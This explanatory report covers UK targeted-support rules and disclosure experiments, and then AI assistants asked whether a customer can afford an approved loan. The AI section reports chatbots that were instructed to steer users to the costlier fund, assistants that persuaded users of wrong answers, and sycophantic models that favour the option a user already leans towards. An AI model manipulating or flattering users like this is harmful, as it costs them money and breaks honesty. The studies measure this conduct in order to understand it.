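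The FCA's *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments* explains that these recommendations do not rest on an in-depth individual assessment but must be suitable and put customers in a better position. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support* adds that firms must still follow the FCA's rules on designing products for particular customers and its Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes.

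Suppose a bank finds 1,000 customers with an emergency fund, no debts on its records and £10,000 to spare, and suggests that they invest the money for at least five years. This is sensible for 900 of them, so the bank has judged correctly for the group. The other 100 would do better to ignore the suggestion because they plan to buy a home next year or owe money to another lender, which the bank doesn't know. They have good reason to check the suggestion against their own plans if they realise that the bank wrote it for a group, but less reason if they think the bank has already done so.

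The FCA published near-final rules in December 2025. Its board confirmed them with only minor changes on 26 February 2026, according to the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions*. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* (2026) reports that applications from firms were open by early March. In its *Targeted Support Consultation Response*, the UK government planned for the service to start in early April.

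### Nine versions of a message from a bank

For the investment experiment in *Reading between the lines*, Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,947 UK adults who had at least £1,000 in savings, did not struggle with debt and seldom invested. Participants imagined that they had an emergency fund and had recently confirmed their savings, goals, age, attitude to risk and debts with their bank. They then opened a message from the bank on a simulated phone.

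Eight of the nine versions suggested opening a stocks and shares ISA, a tax-free investment account, and putting a specific sum into the bank's ready-made moderate-risk portfolio. The shortest version said that the bank had designed the suggestion for people in similar circumstances and believed the customer had savings to cover six months of outgoings. It also warned that investments can fall in value, said to hold them for at least five years, and told anyone unsure to seek independent advice.

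The researchers wrote three additions to this explanation. In the first, the bank admitted that it had limited information and had not fully considered the customer's individual circumstances. In the second, it listed the data behind the suggestion, such as her age group, her lack of debts and her moderate tolerance for risk. In the third, it asked her to consider the suggestion carefully, because it might not know about savings or investments she held elsewhere.

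The full message contained all three additions. Three other versions each left one out, and the shortest had none. Three more each added one form of encouragement to the full message: a claim that certified planners had reviewed the suggestion, a three-step guide to getting started, or a reminder that she could begin with a smaller amount. The ninth gave only general investing guidance, with no recommendation.

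Participants answered 12 multiple-choice questions about what they had read. The scores in the table come from the annex to the FCA's *Reading between the lines* (2025) and cover the five versions that varied the explanation.

| Version of the message | Average score out of 12 | Recall questions, out of 3 | Knew it was more general than advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | 7.87 | 2.11 | 47% |
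| Without the limited-information sentence | 7.67 | 2.03 | 43% |
| Without the list of data | 7.72 | 1.93 | 49% |
| Without the request to consider carefully | 7.89 | 2.09 | 49% |
| Without any of the three | 7.71 | 1.97 | 44% |

Overall understanding hardly changed. The only clear losses were in recall, when the researchers removed the list of data or all three additions.

The last column comes closest to measuring the mistake the FCA was worried about. The question asked how the bank's suggestion differed from financial advice, defining advice as personalised recommendations. Fewer than half of the participants chose "more general", whichever version they saw. The others did not necessarily believe they had received personal advice, because they could also answer that the suggestion was less general than advice or a free version of it. The annex does not say how many chose each. Someone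 who noticed only that the bank wasn't charging might choose "a free version".

The list of data helped people remember facts, probably by repeating them. Without it, the share who knew that they should hold the investment for at least five years fell from 65% to 54%. The remaining text still gave that period, but the list had mentioned it two more times. People did about as well on the question about advice without the list.

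Many participants cannot have read the full message closely. The median participant spent 34 seconds on its roughly 270 words, about half the time most adults would need. The shortest version was less than half as long, and people spent 22 seconds on it.

Encouragement made no clear difference to how many people chose to invest. The three-step guide, which called investing "as easy as 1-2-3", lowered the recall score by 0.14, about as much as removing all three explanations.

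#### The comparison with general guidance

Almond and colleagues concluded that people who saw a targeted suggestion were less likely than those who saw guidance to recognise that the message was more general than personalised advice. The closest published figures come from a different question, about the message's purpose. Of those who saw the full targeted message, 51% agreed that it aimed to provide personalised financial advice, compared with 40% of those who saw guidance.

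Oddly, 40% said this of a page that contained no recommendation. Some people may have agreed out of politeness, or taken any message from their own bank as personal. The 51% therefore overstates how many people the suggestion itself misled, and the 11-point gap better measures its effect. The annex gives no score for the guidance group on the direct question about advice, so the conclusion is hard to check more closely.

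The suggestion had advantages too. More people found it clear (80% against 73%) and supportive (65% against 59%). Fewer than a third of participants thought they had enough information to make an informed decision, but among those who saw guidance the share was under a fifth.

Between 71% and 74% of participants who saw a targeted suggestion agreed that it was meant to make money for the bank. Many of them must also have agreed that it was personalised advice, so people can believe that a firm has looked at their situation and still think it is acting in its own interest.

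Participants who rated their willingness to take risks at 9 or 10 out of 10 were the most willing to act on the message and understood it least. Of this group, 73% chose to invest, compared with 22% of all participants. They averaged 7.05 correct answers and overestimated their score by nearly three questions. They made up less than 5% of the sample, and they may have invested because they like risk, not because they misread the message. Even so, a notice that works for the average customer could fail to help the customers who most need it.

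### Two emails about pensions

In the same research programme, Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on paying into a pension and another on drawing money from it, reported in a second *Reading between the lines* paper.

In the first scenario, 1,017 employees aged 30 to 54 imagined that they paid 4% of their salary into a workplace pension. An email from their provider suggested raising this to 8% and, over time, to more. For someone earning £30,000, the first increase would cost £1,200 a year before tax relief. In the second scenario, 951 people aged 55 to 66 imagined that they were about to retire, had another source of income and had told their provider that they wanted to take money flexibly. The email suggested drawdown, leaving the pension invested and taking money out when needed.

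Half of each sample read only a one-line statement with the suggestion: "This suggestion is considered appropriate for people in similar circumstances as you." The other half also read a fuller notice, which began "This is not personalised advice". It explained that the provider had limited information, listed the groups the customer belonged to, and gave examples of what the provider had not considered. These were other pensions and existing debts for contributions, and the customer's health and any major upcoming expense for drawdown. Both versions of the fuller notice linked to information about regulated advice, and the contributions version also linked to an online calculator.

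In the contributions experiment, the fuller notice raised the average score on nine questions by 0.41, from 6.54. In the drawdown experiment, it raised the average by 0.51. Three of the questions asked what the email had suggested, which the notice did little to clarify. The table shows the share of correct answers to the other six, taken from the pensions annex of the FCA's *Reading between the lines* (2025).

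| Question | Contributions: one line | Contributions: fuller notice | Drawdown: one line | Drawdown: fuller notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the basis for the suggestion? | 57% | 69% | 50% | 69% |
| Where did the data come from? | 64% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| How did the provider use the data? | 60% | 71% | 59% | 65% |
| What kind of support was this? | 67% | 68% | 68% | 71% |
| How does it differ from personalised advice? | 72% | 75% | 74% | 82% |
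| Is it still suitable if your finances change? | 66% | 65% | 68% | 79% |

Nearly all the improvement in the contributions experiment came from the first three rows, which cover the provider's data. The notice gave people those facts, and more people could then repeat them. It helped much less with questions that required them to draw a conclusion. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that chance could easily explain the rise from 72% to 75% on personalised advice, but not the rise from 74% to 82% in the drawdown experiment. The drawdown notice also did more to show that a change in someone's finances could make the suggestion unsuitable, perhaps because it mentioned a coming expense.

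With the fuller notice, fewer people thought the provider was responsible for making sure that the suggestion suited them as individuals. In the contributions group, the share was 40% with only the one-line statement and 31% with the fuller notice. In the drawdown experiment, it fell from 41% to 28%. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, but both are large and in the same direction. More than a quarter of the people who had just read that the email was not personalised advice still expected the provider to have checked that the suggestion was right for them.

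### Why the fuller explanation helped only with pensions

In the investment experiment, the full message raised the overall score by about 1.4 percentage points compared with the shortest version, and the margin of error allows for a rise of up to roughly 3 points. The pension notices raised scores by 4.6 and 5.7 points. The investment experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the best estimates for pensions.

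The most convincing explanation is that the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. The pension notice was compared with a single 12-word sentence. The shortest investment message already contained several sentences about the bank's information, the customer's savings and the risks, so there was less left for the additions to explain. Almond and colleagues suggest this, and add that the pension notice contained the answers to some of the questions. For example, one correct answer was that the data was "limited information" held by the provider, a phrase that appeared in the notice but not in the 12-word sentence.

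The wording also differed, in that no investment message used the phrase "not personalised advice". In the closest sentence, the bank said it did not *fully* consider the customer's circumstances, which a reader could take to mean that it considered most of them.

These differences do not explain why investment participants did so much worse from the start. Only 44% of those who saw the shortest message knew that the suggestion was more general than advice, while 72% and 74% of the pension participants knew it after reading one line. Investment participants had better reasons to think the suggestion was personal. They had just imagined confirming their goals and tolerance for risk with the bank, and the message matched the portfolio to that tolerance and named a sum for them to invest. The two sets of experiments also used different survey panels, and the pension question used the term "personalised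 advice" while the investment question used "financial advice".

Almond and colleagues also point to differences in the samples. Investment participants answered an average of 1.91 of three financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 2.1 in the contributions experiment and 2.4 in the drawdown experiment. Higher literacy was associated with better understanding in all three experiments, so the lower scores may be part of the reason, although the gap between 1.91 and 2.1 is small. Their other suggestion, that the investment participants were younger, does not fit the contributions experiment, where everyone was under 55 and the fuller notice still worked.

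An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the same notice to an investment message and a pension email, with the same short statement as the comparison in both. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a notice can teach people where a suggestion came from if they would otherwise know almost nothing about it. It is less certain that a notice corrects the belief that the suggestion is personal, because only the drawdown experiment showed a clear improvement on that question.

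### Whether a caution can make a suggestion more persuasive

The fuller pension notice was meant to show people the limits of the suggestion. It also made them like the email more.

| Share of participants | Contributions: one line | Contributions: fuller notice | Drawdown: one line | Drawdown: fuller notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or very likely to follow the suggestion | 24% | 39% | 41% | 44% |
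| Found the email useful | 64% | 89% | 73% | 85% |
| Found it supportive | 50% | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| Found it pressuring | 33% | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| Wanted a clearer explanation of how it fitted their finances | 68% | 46% | 69% | 52% |

People who read the notice were also more confident that they could make an informed decision. Their average rating on a ten-point scale was 1.25 points higher in the contributions experiment, up from 4.94, and 0.62 points higher in the drawdown experiment. In the contributions experiment, confidence rose by a quarter while the understanding score rose by 6%.

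The caution itself may well have persuaded people. A company that admits what it doesn't know may seem honest, and in both experiments the notice made people less inclined to think that the email was meant to make money for the provider. A list of a customer's own details may also make a suggestion for a group feel personal. This fits the last row of the table: the notice told people that the provider had not considered their full financial situation, yet fewer of them wanted to know how the suggestion fitted it. They may have felt that the list of groups had already answered that question.

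But besides the caution, the notice gave reasons for the suggestion, a route to proper advice and, in the contributions experiment, a link to a calculator. Any of these could make a sensible person more willing to act. People who saw the one-line version were asked to give up more of their pay with no explanation, so it is no surprise that a third of them felt pressured. The confidence question was also about whether people could make an informed decision, including a decision to do nothing. More information should make people more confident about that, so the rise is not in itself a sign of misplaced trust.

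The other experiments provide little evidence that cautions persuade. The investment messages attracted about as many takers with cautions as without. In the drawdown experiment, the rise from 41% to 44% was too small to distinguish from chance. Those participants had supposedly told their provider that they wanted flexible income, and the email recommended it, so many may have been ready to accept regardless of the notice's wording.

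Greater take-up may also have been a good result, because many workers save too little for retirement and the researchers had screened out people for whom the suggestion was unlikely to be appropriate. The caution's main purpose is to deter people the suggestion does not suit, but because of this screening the experiment could not show whether it does. The researchers did not ask about debt when recruiting for the contributions experiment, although the notice named existing debts as a reason to hesitate.

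In the invented group of 1,000 customers, the suggestion doesn't suit 100. If everyone responded like the participants in the contributions experiment, the fuller notice would raise the number of those 100 who follow the suggestion from 24 to 39. For that number to stay at 24 while overall take-up still rose to 39%, take-up among the other 900 would have to rise to about 41%. This might happen, because people with debts may recognise themselves in the list of things the provider has not considered. The published results do not compare take-up between people with and without such reasons to hesitate.

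Some people did respond to the notice by wanting a second opinion. In the contributions experiment, 33% of those likely to follow the suggestion planned to seek regulated advice when shown the fuller notice, compared with 27% without it. In the drawdown experiment, the figures were 32% and 24%. The researchers did not test these differences either. People were only stating their intentions, and some may not follow through because advice costs money.

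### Limits that do not depend on the wording

If a notice leaves many customers mistaken about what they have received, the rules can instead restrict what a firm may suggest to a group. In its response to the FCA's proposals, Which? (2025) supported clear limits on annuities, combining pensions and high-risk products, because these decisions need more individual advice and a comparison of the whole market. It also preferred specific rules alongside the general principles. It argued that relying on the Consumer Duty alone would be premature, since the duty is fairly new and there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

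An annuity turns a pension into a guaranteed income, and a customer usually cannot undo the purchase. mallowstreet's *FCA shares 'near final' rules for targeted support* reports that firms must direct customers to MoneyHelper's annuity comparison tool before telling them about an annuity broker. The FCA regards this as a "soft break" in the process. Fixed-term annuities are exempt because customers can surrender them. A rule like this helps even customers who believe they have had personal advice, because it shows them other offers before they commit.

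The FCA also changed the stated aim of the service from achieving "better outcomes" to putting customers in a "better position", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT and FCA targeted support and pensions updates* (2025). The new wording probably sets a lower standard for firms, because a firm can judge whether investing spare cash improves someone's position on the day it makes the suggestion, but the outcome depends on the markets. Most participants in the pension experiments would have accepted that, as only about 11% in one and 7% in the other held the provider responsible for later market changes.

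Many more expected the provider to have made sure that the suggestion suited them personally, which could lead to complaints. Pension firms had asked whether they would be liable if a customer took a case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA and the ombudsman issued a joint statement on the subject. A customer who followed a suggestion that suited her group but not her would feel most aggrieved if she had thought it was personal advice.

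Firms that provide targeted support can see which customers act on a suggestion and which soon reverse the decision, by cutting pension contributions again or selling investments well before the five years are up. The experiments could not show this. A high rate of early reversals in one group would suggest that the firm had defined the group too broadly, though people also abandon good decisions when markets fall. Firms could tell these causes apart by asking customers who reverse their decision whether they had a debt or a planned expense when they received the suggestion.

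## AI assistants asked whether to go ahead

Unlike a bank's ready-made message, an AI assistant can answer a customer's questions. Someone who has just passed a lender's check can ask "I was approved for this, can I afford it?" and get an answer about her own case within seconds. The approval is the only evidence in her question, which makes it easy to infer that the loan is suitable for her.

### One household and two possible replies

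Suppose a woman in the United States takes home $2,400 a month. A provider has approved her to pay for a purchase in four monthly instalments of $90. The figures are invented.

| Her month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $2,400 |
| Committed spending, such as rent, food and bills | −$1,950 |
| Instalments on earlier purchases | −$260 |
| Left before the new purchase | $190 |
| New instalment | −$90 |
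| Left after it | $100 |

A careless assistant might congratulate her, say that approval is a good sign because lenders check people before lending, and suggest that she watch her budget. Because it has not asked what she spends, it would give the same reply if her committed spending were $2,100, which would leave her $50 short every month.

A careful assistant would first explain what the approval was based on. The provider expects her to repay, but in the United States it may not have checked whether she can afford to. The assistant would then ask for her pay, committed spending and other instalments, and tell her that she would have about $100 a month left.

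The assistant would also list the information it still lacks, such as whether her pay varies. If it does, a month 5% below normal would cost her $120 and leave her $20 short. A $600 car repair would use up six months of spare money. She will have more to spare each month once her earlier instalments end, so she might do better to wait.

Both assistants could say yes, but only the careful one gives her a way to notice if that answer is wrong, for example because she forgot her car insurance.

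### How people judge advice about money

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites a survey of 4,000 US consumers in which 51% had used AI for financial advice or information. It also cites a survey in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the previous year had used AI tools. The questions differed, so the figures do not necessarily conflict.

To test what makes people trust such advice, Kapadia and colleagues asked 285 US adults to read short accounts of someone facing a financial decision, each followed by a recommendation. They wrote each recommendation in three styles: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the measured tone of a certified financial planner and the chatty manner of an online forum. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one and others saw none.

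Participants found the planner's style clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the assistant's, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it less likely to mislead or do harm, although the recommendation was the same. Separately, a label naming an expert raised their opinion of how much the source knew. When participants ranked all three styles for a new decision, 47% put the planner's first, 29% the forum's and 24% the assistant's. The planner's lead was about the same without labels, and only 7% of participants said the source shown had influenced their ranking.

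A company can instruct an AI model to write like a financial planner. An assistant could therefore gain more trust by changing its tone, without any more information about the user's finances.

The study measured how comfortable people would feel following the advice, but nobody acted on that advice. The researchers had checked every recommendation, so the results cannot show whether people notice bad advice. The topics included credit card debt, emergency savings and a household budget, but no decision involved a lender's approval.

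### When a chatbot promotes the worse product

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people both good and bad advice, with real money at stake. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same index fund, which charged different fees. The table shows what is left of each period's investment after fees, before any growth.

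| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on each purchase | 2 units | 6 units |
| Fee on the final value | 9% | 3% |
| Left from 45 units | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 |
| Left from 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 |

Both funds follow the same index, so the provider that leaves the investor more money after fees is better whatever the market does. Provider A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and Provider B for anyone investing more. Without advice, 64% of participants chose correctly.

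Other participants had to consult an adviser before choosing. The adviser was either a chatbot, which the researchers had told to promote one provider picked at random, or a person who would earn a commission if the participant chose a particular provider. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which identified the better provider in 99% of trial runs when the researchers asked it neutrally.

| Share who chose the better provider | Adviser promoted the better one | Adviser promoted the worse one |
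|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the participant's bank, which might profit | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person earning a commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser earning a commission | 82% | 38% |

The same chatbot helped or harmed people a great deal, depending on its instructions. Even people who understood the choice could be misled. Among participants who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after a chatbot promoted the worse provider. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 participants consulted one.

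Bad advice only slightly lowered participants' satisfaction with the chatbot that had no stated interest. They rated it 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a firm to review its chatbot, but the firm could easily miss a gap that small.

Disclosing the bank's interest made no clear difference. Participants knew that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice but not which choice would earn it, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which option to be suspicious of. A message naming the provider that paid the bank might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and others in which openly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them.

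Unlike the participants, the woman with $100 to spare is choosing whether to buy at all. She may also be harder to sway, because she knows her own finances better than they knew the invented funds. But the experiment suggests that if the company behind her assistant earned money from new loans, a general notice saying so would do little to protect her.

### Following an assistant that has been wrong

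Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people often keep listening to an assistant after it has misled them several times. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Each then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5 that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

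For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer, and 61% switched to its side. Afterwards, students in this group rated how likely they were to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7 on average.

Part of the 61% is unrelated to trust. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that each student had been unsure about, and average confidence was only 21%. They assumed that a student with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which gives (1 − 0.21)/2, or about 40%. By that estimate, roughly 20 more students in every 100 switched than would have by chance.

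Following the assistant was not always a mistake, because it argued for the correct answer in about half of the final conversations. Students gave their ratings after learning the result of the fifth question, so some may have trusted the assistant more when they made their choice than the 2.5 rating suggests.

Feedback had the largest effect. Across the experiments, people who were told the correct answers followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

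A borrower gets feedback late, and it is hard to interpret. If the woman runs short of money in the third month, she can blame the instalment, a high electricity bill or a few meals out. She is unlikely to trace the problem back to a reply she read when she made the purchase.

### Disclaimers, uncertainty and withheld answers

The assistants in these experiments were arguing for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. An honest assistant that sometimes gets things wrong is more common, and researchers have tried several ways of helping people decide when to follow one. A good starting point is an experiment with GPT-4o from 2024, which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) report in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*

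The researchers recruited 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw the model's advice, which was often deliberately wrong, and then answered again. Some saw plain advice, and others saw one of three altered versions. The table shows how each version might look in a reply about the $90 instalment.

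| Version | In a reply about the instalment | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A closing line asking her to check the answer against her own situation | On the logic questions, people got better at choosing when to follow the advice; no such gain on the jars |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Colour on the words the model was least sure of | People followed less wrong advice on the logic questions, but seemed to follow less good advice too |
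| Withheld answer | The four figures, with the last subtraction left to her | Much the same on the logic questions, and people took longer |

No version clearly improved people's judgement on both tasks. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more when they had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one.

The disclaimer, the simplest of the three, did best. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a line that appears under every answer. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), treats their experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. That fits the jar results, but on the logic questions the disclaimer did change behavior.

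A general disclaimer would not help the woman much because it does not tell her what to check. If the assistant says "I don't know whether your pay varies from month to month", she can see which fact to supply. Neither wording is certain to make her more careful, since the fuller notice in one of the FCA's pension experiments made people more inclined to follow the suggestion.

Telling people how uncertain an AI is has had mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which it helped people recognise unreliable advice and rely on it less. But in the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), more detailed displays sometimes backfired. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it at the level of relations discouraged them from checking elsewhere. The displays used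 the model's own uncertainty estimates, which nobody had adjusted to match its real error rate, so more accurate estimates might work better.

In the household example, the main uncertainty is whether she left something out of the 1,950. If she did, the model could calculate 2,400 − 1,950 − 260 − 90 = 100 with complete confidence and still give bad advice. A display of the model's confidence would not reveal the omission.

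Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a more relevant test. They ask a model the same question repeatedly, reword it, add realistic details and then move to related situations, recording when the recommendation changes. If the model still advises going ahead when the question is reworded, but changes its advice once the woman mentions irregular hours, the advice has what they call conditional warrant. The assistant could then tell her "yes, provided your pay is steady".

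In Vardi and Sedoc's tests on choices between two options, independent people tended to agree more with recommendations that held up across more situations. How widely a recommendation held up also captured something that the model's stated confidence did not. The tests assessed recommendations, so they do not show whether users would act more sensibly if a label showed how widely a recommendation holds up.

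### Explaining the basis of a recommendation

An assistant that explains its answer may simply become more convincing. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones.

The woman can check the sum in the careful reply because she knows her own rent. The claim about what the approval tested is harder to check. The best source for it would be a statement from the provider on whether it looked at her income and spending, but even Britain's new rules do not require one.

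Assistants often sound better supported than they are. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real conversations with several AI assistants, including 368,644 answers that users could have questioned. About 32% of these mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 29% of the time.

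Statements of uncertainty were associated with slightly more requests for support relative to disputes. The study cannot show whether the wording caused this or whether anyone checked an answer outside the chat. Its users had shared their conversations or agreed to have them collected, so they may not be typical.

### Assistants that agree too readily

People who ask "I was approved for this, can I afford it?" probably hope to hear yes. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann tested its effects in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Participants said which option they were leaning towards before they consulted a model, and the model gave them 63% more arguments for that option than against it.

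The researchers nevertheless concluded that one-sided conversations don't necessarily distort people's decisions. One possible reason is that someone already leaning towards a purchase would often have made it anyway. The researchers acknowledge the objection that their tasks were not the kind of decision that makes people worry about sycophancy. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, but their assistant was often trying to change people's minds.

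The way a user expresses a preference also matters. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested models on financial tasks and found that performance dropped only slightly or modestly when users contradicted the correct answer. Most models failed, however, when the researchers added information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. An assistant that keeps its answer when a user disputes it might therefore still give way when she says that she has been approved and really wants the sofa.

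### Tests on personal-finance questions

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) contains a test case close to the approval problem. The user owes $12,000 on credit cards at 24% interest and asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. The debt costs about $2,880 a year in interest, so paying it off is almost certainly the better use of spare money. A model passes only if it identifies the debt as the obstacle. It fails if it mentions the debt but suggests coins anyway, or if it tells the user to pay off the debt first but adds options in case they still want to invest.

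By that standard, an assistant would fail the woman if it told her to watch her budget and then encouraged her to go ahead. The standard may be too strict for her, because she might well be able to afford the purchase, but an assistant should still settle the deciding question before it helps with the rest.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026), by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, uses questions written by real people. One person earned about $75,000 a year before tax, paid $1,700 a month in rent and wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. The researchers adjusted the income to about $69,000 for their simulation, and the model replied that the person could "safely" spend more. The advice may have been good, but it shows how readily a model can give permission. Greubel and colleagues summarise the wider finding that following a model's advice could bring households closer to standard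 financial principles, but that the results depend on what people ask.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025), which proposes ways to evaluate model safety for real users, includes the question of how to know whether a house is too expensive. None of these tests gives the model a lender's approval as evidence, and none of the experiments on disclaimers, uncertainty, explanations or disclosure showed people a lender's approval. The case for using these measures to correct the inference that an approved loan is suitable therefore rests on experiments with logic puzzles, fund choices and factual questions.

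An experiment on approvals would not be hard to run. Participants could see the finances of several households, only some of which could afford a purchase. Half would learn that a lender had approved the purchase. They would then read a reply from an AI assistant that either reassured them or explained what the lender had tested. If the explanation worked, it would discourage the households that could not afford the purchase without deterring the others.

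### Advice, shopping and credit in one conversation

In 2026 companies began to put financial advice and credit offers in the same place. In May, OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that American users could connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. The feature was available first to Pro subscribers and from June to Plus subscribers. It works with more than 12,000 financial institutions and can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot move money. OpenAI says that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about their finances, and that the feature does not replace professional advice.

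The company also described features it wants to add with partners such as the software firm Intuit. A user could get a credit card recommendation, see her odds of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT. None of these steps establishes whether she can afford to borrow, but after completing them all in one conversation, she could easily feel that the assistant has checked everything.

OpenAI says a helpful answer should take account of a person's income, spending, debts, goals and timing, and be clear about its assumptions and when it needs more information. The careful reply to the woman does all of this. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the feature on difficult personal-finance tasks, and its default model at launch scored 79 out of 100. That score combines answer quality and accuracy, so it does not show how the model would respond to a user who treats an approval as proof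 that she can afford something.

Other companies are also bringing financial services into AI assistants. The credit reference agency Experian is building a financial marketplace inside ChatGPT, and Klarna, a large buy now, pay later provider, has launched a shopping app there (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card*, 2026). Synchrony, which issues store cards for Amazon and Walmart, is working to let people pay with them in the chat. LendingTree, an American loan marketplace, offers a ChatGPT plug-in that shows mortgage rates (PYMNTS, *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace*, 2026). British customers can also see their Experian credit score in ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude has a similar account-reading feature, which Chen compares with OpenAI's in *Claude Personal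 Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (2026).

An assistant with access to the woman's accounts could find most of the figures for the sum, including her pay, her rent and the $260 in instalments going to other providers. But the accounts might not show how many instalments were left, or that she had agreed to pay for her sister's wedding dress, so the assistant would still need to ask her.

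## How to measure whether trust in an approval is warranted

The shopper with the £600 sofa would probably say she trusts the lender, but that answer means little until she says what she trusts it to be right about. To measure her trust, a researcher needs a statement that somebody can check later, such as "I can make these payments over the next 90 days without cutting essentials, missing another bill or borrowing elsewhere".

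The researcher then records how likely the shopper thinks she is, from 0 to 100%, to manage the payments. The researcher also records what the shopper does, such as buying the sofa, choosing a cheaper one or closing the page. The shopper's trust is warranted if her estimate matches how often people in her position manage the payments.

### Why trust, reliance and understanding can disagree

People's ratings of their trust in a system are a weak guide to their behaviour, though many studies use them that way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they trusted an AI system more followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, and one said "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

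People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems but relied on them heavily, while social barriers kept them from turning to human experts they trusted more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other reasons for relying on a system, including saving time and avoiding risk. A shopper offered a loan at checkout may accept it because the sale ends tonight, whatever she thinks of the lender.

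Wording can also change reliance without changing trust. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers who used a tool that recommended when to work. More detailed estimates and hedged language made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. The hedged version told them what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. A lender that tested a similar change only with a trust survey could miss its effect on reliance.

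A single scale from distrust to trust also can't show when someone feels both. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that the two can coexist, since a person can expect help from a system and still watch it for harm. They acknowledge that there is little empirical work behind the idea, but it fits the FCA's investment experiment, where many people seem to have taken a bank's message as personal advice while doubting its motives. Separate questions about trust and distrust would capture both.

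Even a direct record of behaviour can mislead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Eight of them measured how often people agreed with the advice, a figure that counts a shopper who had already decided to buy as someone who followed the approval. Ten used measures that start from the person's decision before the advice:

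- Relative AI reliance is the share of people who change their minds, among those who began with the wrong decision and then got correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share who stick to their decision, among those who began with the right one and then got wrong advice.

Both measures suit an approval better than an agreement rate does, but they require the researcher to know which decision was right.

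### What each method can miss

Comprehension questions are easy to ask and show whether a shopper knows what the lender checked. But in the FCA's pension experiments, fuller notices mostly taught people facts printed in the notice. A shopper could correctly answer that the lender looked only at her credit record, and the approval could still make her feel much surer that she can afford the sofa.

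A researcher can measure how sure she feels by asking her for a probability before and after the result. Ordinary people can answer such questions. The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, regularly asks households how likely they are to miss a minimum debt payment in the next three months, and the average answer in December 2025 was 15.3%.

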